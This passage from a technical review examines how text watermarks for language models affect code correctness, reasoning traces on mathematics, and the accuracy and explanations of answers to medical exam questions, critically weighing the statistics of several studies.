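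The remaining possible explanation is a fault in the implementation. One such fault may be that the software checks only a limited history for repeated contexts. The limit is 128 in the set-up that Yu and colleagues list for MarkLLM, the toolkit that Nemecek and colleagues also used. If Nemecek and colleagues used the same limit, it would rarely matter, since most of the programs were short. Other faults are possible, and a test with a single set of keys can't distinguish them from an effect of the keys.

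Repeating the Llama test with ten or twenty different keys would show whether the loss came from the key or from a condition of the proof that failed in practice. If some keys raised the score and others lowered it, the key caused the loss. If nearly all of them lowered it by a similar amount, a condition failed. A key effect still matters to users, because a provider that runs one key gives every customer the same three-point loss, but the provider could test several keys on code and avoid any that lower the score.

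### Programs the watermark left unchanged

Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. In these programs the model gave each token such a high probability that reshaping the probabilities never changed which token was drawn. The watermark therefore could not have broken these programs, and they contain no evidence of the key because the unmarked model wrote the same text.

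Including these programs in the average also understates the loss where the watermark had an effect. If a quarter to a third of the programs can't change, Llama's 3.1-point average loss comes entirely from the rest, which lose 4.1 to 4.5 points on average. The share of identical programs would be easier to interpret alongside the same share for two unmarked runs with different seeds, which would show how much of the agreement arises because the problems have only one easy solution.

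Detection on code was close to chance. The AUROC was 0.55 on Gemma and 0.57 on Llama, so a watermarked program scored higher than an unmarked one only slightly more than half the time. On full-length prose, the AUROC was 0.78 and 0.82. These results use a simple average of the keyed scores, and Google's trained detector might do somewhat better. But Lee and colleagues tested a different scheme that failed on code in the same way, so the main cause is probably that code leaves the model little choice of tokens.

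This weak signal complicates a comparison by Nemecek and colleagues, who contrast their small losses with the large ones that Lee and colleagues measured for the green list and conclude that the two-candidate setting cuts the loss to a few points at most. But the green-list watermarks in that table were strong enough to reach an AUROC above 0.9, and a green-list watermark too weak to detect would also do little harm. A fair test would tune both schemes to the same detection rate on the same model, though on short programs the distribution-preserving scheme may be unable to reach a useful rate at all.

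The tradeoff between detection and correctness also appears in diffusion language models, which fill in tokens across a text instead of writing from left to right. *TIDEmark* (2026) compares watermarks for one such model, LLaDA-Instruct, on HumanEval. With one watermark, 30.5% of programs were correct, and the watermark was detected in 23.8% of cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. With a stronger watermark, detection rose to 81.1%, but only 22.0% of programs were correct.

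All of these tests used short, self-contained problems and fairly small models. In the Gemma run, fewer than one program in a hundred reached 200 tokens. Production code is much longer and contains more names, comments and design decisions, so a detector would have more evidence and a single key would have more opportunities to bias the result. Larger models have the opposite effect, since they tend to be more certain of each token.

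## Mathematics and the hidden reasoning of reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before it answers. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace can run to thousands of tokens as the model tries an approach, checks it, drops it and starts again. Special markers separate the trace from the answer, and many chatbots show the user only the answer. A provider that watermarks such a model has to choose whether to watermark both the trace and the answer or only the answer.

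The argument against watermarking a hidden reasoning trace is that detectors work on text people share. Since the trace is never shared, watermarking it risks damaging the reasoning without helping detection. The argument for watermarking reasoning is that it could help detect copying. *TextSeal*, which describes a Gumbel-max watermark from Meta, reports that a model trained on watermarked output inherits a detectable part of the signal. A company that shows its model's reasoning could use this to find out whether a competitor had trained on that reasoning.

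### Errors that spread and errors the model repairs

Each step of a trace builds on the steps before it. If a watermark makes a model write "odd" where it should have written "even", the rest of the trace may be valid reasoning from a false premise. In the earlier 20-step example, a green-list watermark with δ = 2 cut the success rate from 82% to 63%, but that calculation assumed the model never recovers from a mistake. A longer trace has more steps that can go wrong, but it also gives the model more chances to catch its mistakes. The table extends the example to 200 steps and to models that correct some of their errors.

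| Errors the model repairs | 20 steps, unmarked → marked | 200 steps, unmarked → marked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% → 63% | 13% → 1% |
| 80% | 96% → 91% | 67% → 40% |
| 99% | 99.8% → 99.5% | 98% → 96% |

A model that makes an error in 1% of its steps can only solve 200-step problems reliably if it repairs nearly all of its errors. The watermark reduces such a model's accuracy only a little, but it makes the reasoning longer because every repair takes extra text. In this example, the error rate per step rises from 1% to 1.3% at δ = 1, 4.7% at δ = 3 and 15.5% at δ = 5. Over 200 steps, the strongest setting produces about 31 errors to repair, compared with two without the watermark. The watermark also changes the tokens in the repairs, which the table doesn't account for, and may make the model treat a correct step as a possible error.

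Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, wrote the opening sentence of a response for Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model, and applied the watermark from the next token on. On a question about a blood smear, a misleading opening did not change the unwatermarked model's accuracy of 31%. With a green-list watermark on the continuation, accuracy fell to 14.5% at δ = 1 and 6.1% at δ = 3, over 200 runs with varying keys. Their comparison has no watermarked run without the misleading opening, so the opening may account for only part of the drop. They also used only three hand-picked questions, so the results show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

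### Marking everything or only the answer

The same researchers ran the most direct test of whether to watermark the reasoning trace or only the answer. They gave four open reasoning models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is drawn from US medical licensing exams. Each model answered without a watermark, with a green-list watermark on the answer only, and with the watermark on both trace and answer. The watermarked runs used δ = 1, 3 and 5. The researchers used one sampling seed throughout and ran the detector only on the answer.

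| Model | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, answer marked, δ = 5 | Accuracy, all marked, δ = 5 | Extra length, all marked, δ = 3 | Extra length, all marked, δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.2% | 58.9% | 57.2% | 29% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 82.1% | 27% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 92.3% | 90.8% | 89.8% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 94.6% | 94.1% | 77.1% | 13% | 36% |

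The clearest effect was on length. At δ = 1, watermarking the whole output lengthened it by less than 5%, but the detector caught only 7–26% of the answers. At δ = 3, the output grew by 13–29%, and the detector caught 82–99%. When only the answer was watermarked, the length stayed within 4% of normal at every strength.

Much of the extra text was circular. In one trace, the model established that a calcium level was normal, then doubted this and checked again. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a stronger watermark causes more errors and so more repairs. Repeated phrases may also contribute, because they get the same green list each time, as in WaterBench's looping answers. Either the provider or a customer billed by the token pays for the longer trace.

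Three of the four models lost only 1.5 to 2.5 points of accuracy with everything marked at δ = 5. The standard error of these differences is roughly 0.9 to 1.6 points, and only the 70B model's loss clearly exceeds it. Qwen3.5-27B lost 17.5 points. A likely reason is the limit of 10,000 tokens per response, since this model writes the longest traces of the four and a response that never reaches an answer is scored as wrong. A rough calculation supports this explanation. At four characters per token, the limit is about 40,000 characters, while this model's unmarked responses averaged about 13,000. If 17.5% of the responses ran to the limit and the rest kept their usual length, the average would rise by about 4,700 characters, and the measured rise was 4,761. The match is partly luck, because the other responses probably grew too, but it suggests that self-correction protects accuracy only while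 the model has tokens left.

Rieff and colleagues conclude that watermarking only the answer has almost no effect on accuracy. This holds at δ = 3, where the largest loss was 0.7 points. At δ = 5, all four models scored 0.3 to 2.1 points lower than without a watermark. Each of these losses could be noise, since the 8B model gained 1.8 points from answer-only watermarking at δ = 1. Still, a strong bias toward green-list tokens can change an answer that follows from sound reasoning, because the watermark also applies to the answer letter.

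The researchers also had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compare the responses on six scales without knowing which were watermarked. Watermarking the whole response made the reasoning much less efficient and the terminology less precise. It had smaller effects on coherence and on how well the model dealt with the wrong options, and hardly any on whether the answer followed from the reasoning. Watermarking only the answer matched the unmarked model on all six scales. For the 8B model at δ = 5, Gemini flagged a risk of harm to patients in 63.7% of fully watermarked responses and 55.7% of those with only the answer watermarked. For the three larger models, the two rates differed by less than a percentage point.

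Leaving the trace unmarked makes the answer harder to detect. For the 70B model at δ = 3, the detector caught 59% of answers when only the answer was watermarked and 82% when the trace was too, although it read only the answer both times. The researchers attributed part of the difference to longer output. Copying is another plausible cause, because answers often repeat phrases from the trace, and tokens that were green there are green again when the same tokens precede them. A provider that leaves the trace unmarked might therefore need a stronger watermark on the answer, which would offset some of the advantage. For the 70B model, marking only the answer at δ = 5 gave a detection rate of 92% and an accuracy of 90.8%, and lengthened the output by 1%. Marking both the trace and the answer at δ = 3 gave 82% and 91.4%, and lengthened the output by 20%.

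### ReasonMark

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, propose a watermark designed for reasoning models. Their method, ReasonMark, leaves the trace unmarked but uses its content to decide how strongly to mark each token of the answer. It works in four steps:

1. After the model has finished reasoning, the software scores the words in its vocabulary by their role in the trace. To score highly, a word must have been probable at points where the model's predictions shifted sharply and stayed probable later, and it must also have been a close contender at some step and remained among the top candidates afterwards.
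2. It takes the embeddings of the top-scoring words, which are the lists of numbers the model uses to represent them, and finds the direction along which they vary most. This direction is a rough summary of what the reasoning was about.
3. While the model writes its answer, the software chooses a green list from the previous token as usual. Each green token gets its own boost, δ = 1.5 + 3s, where s measures how closely the token's embedding points in the summary direction, on a scale from −1 to 1.
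4. After each token, the software shifts the summary direction slightly towards the token just written.

A green token unrelated to the reasoning gets a boost of 1.5, and one with s = 0.3 gets 2.4. The detector only counts green tokens, so it needs neither the trace nor the summary direction.

Liu and colleagues compared ReasonMark with 12 other watermarks on GSM8K and on AIME, a much harder American high-school competition whose answers are all whole numbers. They used two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

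| Watermark | AIME, Qwen3 | AIME, DeepSeek | GSM8K, Qwen3 | GSM8K, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.03 | 71.52 | 94.01 | 95.21 |
| ReasonMark | 69.86 | 71.34 | 93.96 | 95.14 |
| EWD | 69.52 | 71.04 | 93.67 | 94.76 |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 69.23 | 70.67 | 92.98 | 94.16 |
| SWEET | 66.01 | 67.28 | 93.74 | 94.82 |
| Hu and colleagues' unbiased watermark | 65.51 | 66.83 | 92.17 | 93.21 |
| Unigram (one green list for the whole text) | 56.02 | 57.36 | 93.88 | 94.94 |
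| SynthID-Text | 52.34 | 53.65 | 90.53 | 91.46 |
| Six others | 63.0–69.2 | 64.2–70.6 | 92.5–93.8 | 93.7–94.9 |

ReasonMark has the smallest loss in every column, but its lead over the next best methods is tiny. The AIME problems come from the competitions of 1983 to 2024, about 1,000 in all. At 71% accuracy, the difference between two runs on 1,000 problems has a standard error of about two points. ReasonMark's gap to the unmarked DeepSeek model is 0.18 points, and its lead over the ordinary green list is 0.67. Averaging over many runs would reduce the noise, and Liu and colleagues did average over several, but they report neither the number of runs nor any margins of error.

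The gaps between the models in the table are also oddly regular. On AIME, the DeepSeek model beats Qwen3 by 1.2 to 1.5 points for every watermark, including the ones that lower scores by 18 points. If a single run is uncertain by about a point, gaps this even would require more than a hundred runs per entry. The order of the top few methods means little until someone repeats the experiment with margins of error.

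The large losses and one small loss are more informative. An ordinary green list with δ = 2 lowered AIME scores by less than a point, compared with 19 points in the 20-step example without repairs. These models evidently correct most of the errors the watermark causes, or are nearly certain at most of the steps that matter.

Unlike the ordinary green list, ReasonMark leaves the reasoning trace unmarked and adjusts the watermark's strength for each token. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. Liu and colleagues tested ReasonMark without its careful choice of words from the trace on ordinary web text, where perplexity rose from 10.3 to 12.9, but not on mathematics. The medical results suggest that leaving the trace unmarked accounts for most of the benefit, because a plain green list applied only to the answer already came close to the unmarked model. Running this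 answer-only green list on AIME would show whether the summary direction adds anything.

### Other tests on mathematics

Earlier work found little harm on mathematics, at least in larger models. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that watermarks had no significant effect on Llama models' performance on GSM8K and other problems that need exact answers, and that the differences shrank as the models got bigger. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) covers watermarks that developers train into a model's weights instead of applying during sampling. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, stayed within about two points of the original model's.

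Diffusion language models show larger losses. They don't generate text from left to right, so the preceding token, which a green-list watermark needs for its seed, may not exist yet. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) handles this by averaging the green-list boost over the tokens that might end up in that position. It also favours tokens likely to make their neighbours green. The paper compares this method with a simple version that marks a token only when its context is already in place.

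The researchers averaged accuracy over six tests, including GSM8K. LLaDA-8B scored 59.4% without a watermark and between 53.7% and 56.0% with the new method, depending on its settings. Dream-7B scored 50.4% without a watermark and between 47.0% and 50.1% with the new method. The simple version lowered LLaDA's accuracy less, to between 55.5% and 58.5%, but cut Dream's to between 32.9% and 35.8%. The new method's detection rate was 99% throughout, against 49% to 83% for the simple version. However, the researchers measured detection and accuracy on different text, using a temperature of 0.5 for detection and 0.1 for accuracy, and a watermark usually has less influence at the lower temperature.

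An average over several tests can hide a loss on mathematics. *DenMark* (2026) compares four watermarks on LLaDA1.5-8B and reports each test separately. With the paper's own method, accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points on the three multiple-choice tests, but it fell from 57.6% to 51.8% on GSM8K, a mathematics test. The other three watermarks scored between 51.4% and 53.2% on GSM8K. The standard error of these differences is about two points, so all four losses are probably real. The other three watermarks lost more on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, than on GSM8K, with accuracy falling by 6.0 to 11.3 points.

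### Distribution-preserving watermarks on long traces

Google and Anthropic use a distribution-preserving method, so the green-list results are weak evidence about their models. In theory, such a watermark can cover the reasoning trace without lowering average accuracy, because the averaging argument treats the trace and the answer as one text. The argument holds even if one early token decides everything that follows.

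*TextSeal* tests this on Qwen3.5-27B with a Gumbel-max watermark that occasionally switches to a second key. The model could use up to 3,000 reasoning tokens, and the researchers varied the reasoning temperature to change the watermark's strength.

| Test | Temperature 0.6, unmarked | Temperature 0.6, marked | Temperature 1, unmarked | Temperature 1, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 40.1% | 41.1% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
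| MATH | 79.8% | 79.8% | 78.4% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The marked model scored higher in three of the six comparisons and lower in one. The researchers repeated some of the tests with other random seeds and keys, and found that the differences were no larger than those between seeds or keys. This is the best evidence so far that a distribution-preserving watermark leaves mathematical reasoning intact. The evidence is somewhat weaker because the 3,000-token limit probably cut off many attempts at the harder problems, leaving less text for the watermark to disturb.

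The SynthID-Text result in Liu and colleagues' table seems to contradict this. The method lost about 18 points on AIME with both models, while the unbiased watermark of Hu and colleagues, which also preserves the distribution in theory, lost between four and five. Losses of that size suggest that a condition of the proof was not met. Liu and colleagues may have run SynthID-Text with more than two candidates per match, as Yu and colleagues did in their tests on code. Repeated phrases are another possible cause, if the software stored only a limited number of contexts. This limit hardly matters in a program of 100 tokens, but a trace of several thousand may repeat phrases such as "let me check that" many times, and a repeated context that is no longer stored gets the same random numbers again. A model that goes back to try another approach could then repeat its earlier one.

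One result in *TextSeal* may point to a milder problem of this kind. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, answered 6,000 questions in five languages. Its traces averaged 240 tokens with the watermark and 207 without it, an increase of 16%. *TextSeal* attributes this to sampling variance, but the traces were longer in all five languages, by between 5% and 28%, and chance alone would push all five in the same direction only one time in 16. The averaging argument predicts no change in average length, because length is a property of a single response. However, most of the paper's experiments also watermarked repeated contexts, on the grounds that repeats are rare. A few traces stuck in loops would be enough to raise the average. Comparing medians, or counting very long traces, would show whether that happened.

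No experiment described here tested the two-candidate tournament on long traces with a full record of used contexts, several keys and a generous token limit. That test would come closest to what users of Gemini and Claude would experience, and it should measure trace length as well as answer accuracy. The experiments also didn't compare full and answer-only marking for a distribution-preserving scheme. Users can't resolve these questions themselves, because they can't run a detector on reasoning they never see.

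## Medical questions: right answers with faulty reasoning

The mathematics tests scored only the final answer, but someone who asks a model about a patient also reads the explanation and may act on a drug name or lab value in it. Rieff and colleagues, who ran the medical experiment on hidden reasoning traces, also checked the explanations of ordinary chat models. Under some watermarks, the models chose the right option almost as often as they did without a watermark, but gave many more faulty reasons for it. How far this applies to commercial watermarks depends on how strong the researchers had to make theirs.

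### Five watermarks on medical exams

The study used two sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. MedQA, the set from US licensing exams, has four options per question. MedXpertQA-MM has five options and adds one to six images, such as scans or tissue slides. Eleven language models, four of them reasoning models, answered the first set, and seven vision-language models answered the second. Apart from the reasoning models, each model explained its reasoning and then gave a letter. The researchers compared five watermarks:

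- the green list, which they strengthened by raising δ;
- SynthID-Text, which they strengthened by adding candidates to each match;
- the Gumbel-max watermark, with an optional setting that gives the keyed noise more weight than the model's probabilities;
- DiPmark, which lines up the token probabilities in a keyed order, drops the first half of the line and doubles the rest;
- PPL, a scheme by Gloaguen and colleagues that favours tokens with high keyed scores, subject to a limit on how much the text's perplexity may rise.

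To compare explanations, the researchers used the weakest setting of each scheme that reached a 99% detection rate, which earlier work treats as the level regulators would need. A later section discusses whether European law requires that much. They made an exception for DiPmark, running it only in its distribution-preserving form, which the detector caught between 25% and 95% of the time, depending on the model.

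Google's Gemini 3 Flash then checked each response for eight kinds of defect, without being given the correct answer or whether the response was watermarked. The defects included invented medical terms, real terms applied to the wrong thing, misread details of the case, contradictions, and confident errors, which are fluent arguments built on a false premise without any hedging. Rieff and colleagues call a response "faulty but correct" if it has the right letter and at least one defect.

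### Stable accuracy, worse explanations

For most models, accuracy with the watermark stayed within or close to the 95% confidence interval of the unmarked model, but some models' explanations got much worse. The table shows five models without a watermark and with SynthID-Text at the strong settings used for the audit.

| Model | Accuracy | Faulty but correct, of all answers | Faulty, of correct answers | Confident errors | Invented terms per 100 questions |
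|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 81.4% → 78.2% | 11.4% → 26.3% | 14% → 34% | 12.3% → 26.0% | 0.3 → 6.9 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (medical) | 73.6% → 62.2% | 12.9% → 27.5% | 18% → 44% | 13.9% → 37.9% | 0.0 → 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.8% → 90.9% | 8.1% → 9.3% | 9% → 10% | 6.9% → 8.9% | 0.1 → 0.3 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical, images) | 23.9% → 21.8% | 13.7% → 19.2% | 57% → 88% | 55.3% → 81.5% | 1.5 → 40.7 |
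| Gemma-4-31B (images) | 56.2% → 55.2% | 9.2% → 8.9% | 16% → 16% | 12.2% → 12.6% | 0.3 → 1.1 |

The effect is clearest in Phi-4, which lost 3.2 points of accuracy while its faulty-but-correct rate more than doubled. Rieff and colleagues do not say what this rate is a share of, but it must be a share of all answers, because on Lingshu-7B it is only 13.7% even though 55% of the correct answers contained a confident error. The fourth column therefore divides the rate by accuracy to give the share of correct answers that were faulty. For Phi-4, that share rose from about one in seven without the watermark to one in three with it.

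The choice of denominator matters most for weak models. MedGemma-4B's faulty-but-correct rate barely changed as a share of all answers, from 16.5% to 16.9%, and Rieff and colleagues take this to mean that the measure failed to detect the harm. But the model also gave fewer correct answers, and the share of correct answers with a defect rose from about 68% to 80%.

Stable accuracy is weak evidence that watermarks don't harm the small vision-language models. Lingshu-7B and MedGemma-4B scored about 24% without a watermark, and random guessing among five options would average 20%, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

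Some of the errors would be hard to spot without medical training. One watermarked answer prescribed "pentaprazole", which does not exist, instead of the stomach drug pantoprazole. Another attributed an effect to "plutonium channels" instead of potassium channels. A third claimed that benzodiazepines make a certain channel in nerve cells stay open longer. Barbiturates do that, and benzodiazepines make it open more often.

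A model can still choose the right letter despite such mistakes because it needs only enough of the argument to pick an option. Rieff and colleagues gave the judge an example about a boy with anaemia after an antibiotic. One response correctly diagnoses an enzyme deficiency. The other diagnoses a defect of the red cell membrane, but picks enzyme deficiency after noticing it among the options. Both earn full marks. Models without watermarks also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. *GPT-4 Vision*, a review of that model's uses in radiology, cites a study that found a faulty rationale behind 35% of the model's correct answers.

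The watermarks caused different kinds of errors. PPL mostly corrupted spelling, adding 89 misspelt terms per 100 questions even on the otherwise stable Llama-3.1-70B. The green list and SynthID-Text led to more invented and misused terms. On image questions, the green list increased Lingshu-7B's false claims about the picture from 0.77 to 1.14 per question and slightly reduced its correct ones. Gemma-4-31B's claims about images barely changed.

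The judge also recorded abstentions, in which a model doesn't commit to an option. The paper doesn't report the abstention rate, so it doesn't show whether a watermark makes a model more or less likely to answer.

### How strong the watermarks had to be

Phi-4 needed five candidates per match to reach 99% detection, so its doubled rate of faulty reasoning belongs to a distortionary version of SynthID-Text and not to the two-candidate one in Gemini. The accuracy figures in the paper's appendix allow a direct comparison on MedQA:

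| Model | Unmarked | Two candidates (detection rate) | Strongest setting (candidates, detection rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.2% | 69.5% (91%) | 68.8% (4, 100%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 71.7% (86%) | 48.4% (4, 100%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 81.5% | 81.2% (48%) | 79.3% (5, 99%) |
| UltraMedical-70B | 86.6% | 87.0% (67%) | 63.1% (6, 99%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.0% | 89.8% (38%) | 90.3% (6, 93%) |
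| OpenBioLLM-70B | 73.8% | 75.9% (23%) | 59.2% (6, 93%) |

With two candidates, three models scored higher than without a watermark and three scored lower. Across these six and the seven vision-language models, accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points, which is well within the noise. This is good evidence that the two-candidate version does not lower accuracy on medical exams, as expected from the averaging argument.

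The explanations followed the same pattern on Phi-4. Without a watermark, about 12% of its correct answers contained a confident error. The rate was about 13.7% with two or three candidates, 19.1% with four and 25.0% with five. Rieff and colleagues describe this as a cliff, because quality stays near the baseline up to roughly 90% detection and then falls sharply. The small rise at the low end is probably noise, since the rate was 14.2% with a green-list watermark so weak that the detector caught only 6% of answers. As the green-list watermark got stronger, the rate rose more gradually, reaching 21.6% at the strongest setting.

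They conclude that a SynthID-Text deployment strong enough for a regulator would lie beyond the cliff. That follows only if the provider reaches the required detection rate by adding candidates. Longer text also raises the detection rate, without distortion, and these responses were typically 250 to 450 words long. The conclusion holds for a provider that must detect nearly every answer of that length, especially from a model with low entropy.

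Part of the difference between models arises because equal detection required much stronger watermarks on some models than on others. The green list reached 99% detection at δ = 2 on Llama-3.1-8B but needed δ = 4 on Llama-3.1-70B. On OpenBioLLM-70B, it reached only 98.8% even at δ = 5. That model lost 0.4 points of accuracy at δ = 2 and 18.9 points at δ = 5.

Watermark strength can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B lost only 0.6 points with a green list almost as strong. Both models have 70 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain it either. Rieff and colleagues found that medical models and small models tended to lose the most accuracy, but they tested few models of each kind. These results suggest that robustness has to be measured for each model.

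Perplexity was again a poor predictor of accuracy loss. With PPL set to allow no extra perplexity on average, UltraMedical-70B's accuracy still fell from 86.6% to 80.2%. The green list clearly raised Gemma-3-12B's perplexity but did not change its accuracy.

DiPmark did the least damage of the five watermarks, which fits its guarantee. It was also the least detectable at the settings the researchers compared, so it might not do the least damage at equal detection rates.

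The paper's figures for lost accuracy do not always agree. For UltraMedical-70B under PPL, the accuracy table implies a loss of 16.6 points, the text gives 31 and the audit table gives 39.5. For Llama-3.1-8B under SynthID-Text, the accuracy table implies a loss of 24 points, but the audit table gives 2.0. The audits may have used different settings or subsets of questions in these cases. Phi-4's loss is 2.2 points in one table and 3.2 in the other, but this difference doesn't affect any conclusions about the model.

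### How far to trust the AI judge

A board-certified physician annotated 500 single responses and 150 pairs from four combinations of model and watermark, without knowing which model or watermark had produced them. Rieff and colleagues measured the physician's agreement with the AI judge using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.76 for confident errors and 0.75 for invented terms, which is substantial agreement, but only 0.42 for misapplied terms and 0.44 for misread details of the case.

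The evidence is therefore strongest for invented terms and confident errors, which both rose sharply in the vulnerable models. The faulty-but-correct rate is less reliable, because one doubtful flag of any kind marks a response as faulty. But an overly strict judge would inflate the rate with and without a watermark, so strictness alone is unlikely to have doubled it.

The researchers also had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the same samples. Its agreement with Gemini was 0.80 on invented terms and 0.50 on misapplied ones. This adds less than the physician's check, since two language models may make the same mistakes about medicine.

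In a smaller test, a clinician rated two models' answers to five image questions as acceptable, borderline or unacceptable. The harm rate counted an unacceptable answer as one and a borderline answer as a half. Lingshu-7B's rate was about 0.27 without a watermark and between 0.5 and 0.8 with the strongest ones. Gemma-4-31B's rate stayed around 0.12, except under the strongest PPL setting, where it reached about 0.40.

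However, each watermarked figure is based on only five answers. If the true rate were 0.27, a figure from five answers would typically vary by about 0.2 in either direction by chance. The researchers compared these figures with an interval calculated from 250 unmarked answers, which is much too narrow for groups of five. A rate of 0.8 is still hard to explain by chance, but a rate of 0.5 is not. The researchers present the panel as a qualitative check, and five answers per figure can't support more than that.

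The study is also limited by its use of multiple-choice questions. In a discharge letter or a conversation with a patient, people rely on the explanation itself, and there are no answer options to steer the model back to the right conclusion. Exam accuracy could therefore understate the harm a distortionary watermark does in ordinary clinical writing, though no one has measured by how much.

### One seed and one key

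The audits had no seed control, which undermines one of the paper's main results, that up to 40% of the pairs in which both answers were correct contained mutually exclusive diagnostic claims.

That figure comes from the small vision-language models. On MedGemma-4B, the share was 38.3% under Gumbel-max and 35.0% under DiPmark, even though DiPmark hardly changed the rate of invented terms. The green list, at a much more damaging setting, gave 31.7%. The most likely explanation is that a model whose accuracy is close to chance gives a different account of the case almost every time it runs. For Phi-4 under SynthID-Text, the share is 3.3% in the main table and 15.4% in the appendix, which is another reason not to rely on this measure.

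Benchmark scores also vary between runs. *TextSeal* repeated five mathematics, code and general-knowledge tests with five seeds or five keys, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 points. A fall of two or three points in one model's accuracy may therefore be due to chance, but an increase from 11.4% to 26.3% in correct answers with faulty reasoning is far too large for chance to explain.

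The fixed key matters most for the distribution-preserving schemes. Under DiPmark, Phi-4's rate of correct answers with faulty reasoning rose by 3.6 points. Rieff and colleagues report this increase as statistically significant and attribute it to the fixed key and possible repeated seeds. *AutoMark* (2026), which describes an automated search for better watermarks, also notes mild quality losses under schemes that are distortion-free in theory. *SimpleMark* treats a guarantee that holds only on average over keys as inadequate for many applications.

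The DiPmark results give some support to this explanation. The faulty-but-correct rate rose by 1.0 to 3.6 points on all seven ordinary language models tested on MedQA. If the changes were independent and due to chance, all seven would rise only once in 128 tries. But four of the seven are Llama 3 models with the same vocabulary, so a given key would tend to favour the same words in all of them. On the image questions, the rate rose on three models and fell on four. Running DiPmark with ten keys would show whether the key caused the rises on MedQA, and would take little computation compared with the rest of the study.

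### Where an argument takes the wrong turn

Rieff and colleagues think much of the harm happens at branching points, where the model commits to one reading of the evidence. The watermark disturbs a branching point in only some questions, so averaging over many benchmark questions would dilute the effect.

They tested this by writing the first sentence of the model's response to three image questions, including the blood smear question from the previous section. Another was about a five-year-old boy with swelling and blood in his urine two weeks after a skin rash, which are classic signs of kidney inflammation after a streptococcal infection. The inserted sentence described the signs of a different kidney disease. Without a watermark, the model mostly identified the mismatch with the boy's history, and its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 60.7%. With the PPL watermark on the rest of the response,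 accuracy was 43.5%.

On the remaining question, about a thyroid cancer, the inserted sentence was a hint that raised the unmarked model's accuracy from 35.3% to 53.3%. With the same hint, accuracy was 38.0% under the green list at δ = 3 and 39.0% under PPL. The two schemes work differently, so the similar losses suggest that the cause is distortion at a sensitive step rather than something specific to one algorithm. The keys also varied between runs, which avoids the fixed-key problem.

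Rieff and colleagues say that the watermark suppresses helpful cues. But they report no watermarked runs without the hint, so the watermark may instead lower accuracy on the thyroid question from 35% to 20%, with the hint still adding its usual 18 points. Both watermarks were distortionary, so the results don't carry over to distribution-preserving schemes.

### An earlier study of medical text

Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues (2025), in *Factuality Beyond Coherence*, had already reported that watermarks make medical text less accurate. They used three medical models with seven or eight billion parameters to complete passages, answer health questions and summarise patients' questions. The watermarks were the green list at δ = 2, SWEET, DiPmark and EXP-edit, a distribution-preserving scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues. GPT-4o rated coherence, relevance and factual accuracy from 1 to 5, and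 the ratings fell by 3% to 37%, depending on the task and watermark.

They conclude that watermarks often hurt factual content more than coherence, but their averages give little support for this. Relevance, which they count as a measure of factual content, fell by 12.4%, coherence by 11.6% and factual accuracy by 11.1%, and these drops are too close together to rank.

Rieff and colleagues dismiss the findings of Hastuti and colleagues as unreliable for three reasons. The first is that the study used instruction-tuned models without the chat formatting they were trained on. This criticism looks fair, at least for the question-answering test, which gave the model a ten-word question and no instructions. A model used this way may ramble with or without a watermark.

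The second criticism is that responses were capped at 25 tokens, too few for reliable detection. This seems mistaken, unless the cap comes from the software that accompanies the paper. The paper describes responses of about 200 tokens for two of the three tasks and prints a sample answer much longer than 25 tokens. It also reports a 99.5% detection rate for the green list on health questions, which would be very hard to reach with 25 tokens.

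The third is that the study lacks a paired unmarked baseline for measuring hallucinations, which is partly right. Hastuti and colleagues found that watermarked texts contained 3.6 to 4.4 disease terms per 200 tokens that were absent from a human-written reference, but they give no such count for unmarked text. The count would also include correct terms that the reference omits. They do report that the share of terms with a clearly different meaning was higher in watermarked text than in unmarked text, by 0.6 points for DiPmark and about 3 points for the green list and SWEET.

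The study also lacked a seed control, a second set of unmarked answers generated with a different random seed. It scored each watermarked text by how similar its meaning was to that of the unmarked text. The unmarked text scored 1.000 because it was compared with itself, but a second unmarked answer would also have scored below 1.000. The missing control also makes the ratings hard to interpret. DiPmark's ratings fell by 3% to 10% on health questions, and it is unclear how much of that drop the watermark caused.

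The result that looks worst for distribution-preserving watermarks is the least believable. With EXP-edit, GPT-4o's ratings of passages completed by Meditron-7B, the study's main model, were 34% to 37% lower, and perplexity on the same task rose from 9.7 to 26.6. A scheme that preserves each token's distribution shouldn't nearly triple perplexity, so the marked and unmarked texts probably came from different sampling settings, or the implementation was faulty. On the newer MedLlama-3-8B, ratings for health questions fell by only 6% to 8% with EXP-edit, about as much as with DiPmark.

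## Copying facts from a supplied text

Many applications give a language model a document and have it answer questions about the text. For example, a search assistant may fetch a web page and have the model answer from it, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. The model only has to copy the right date or name from the page into its reply, so it doesn't need to know the answer beforehand.

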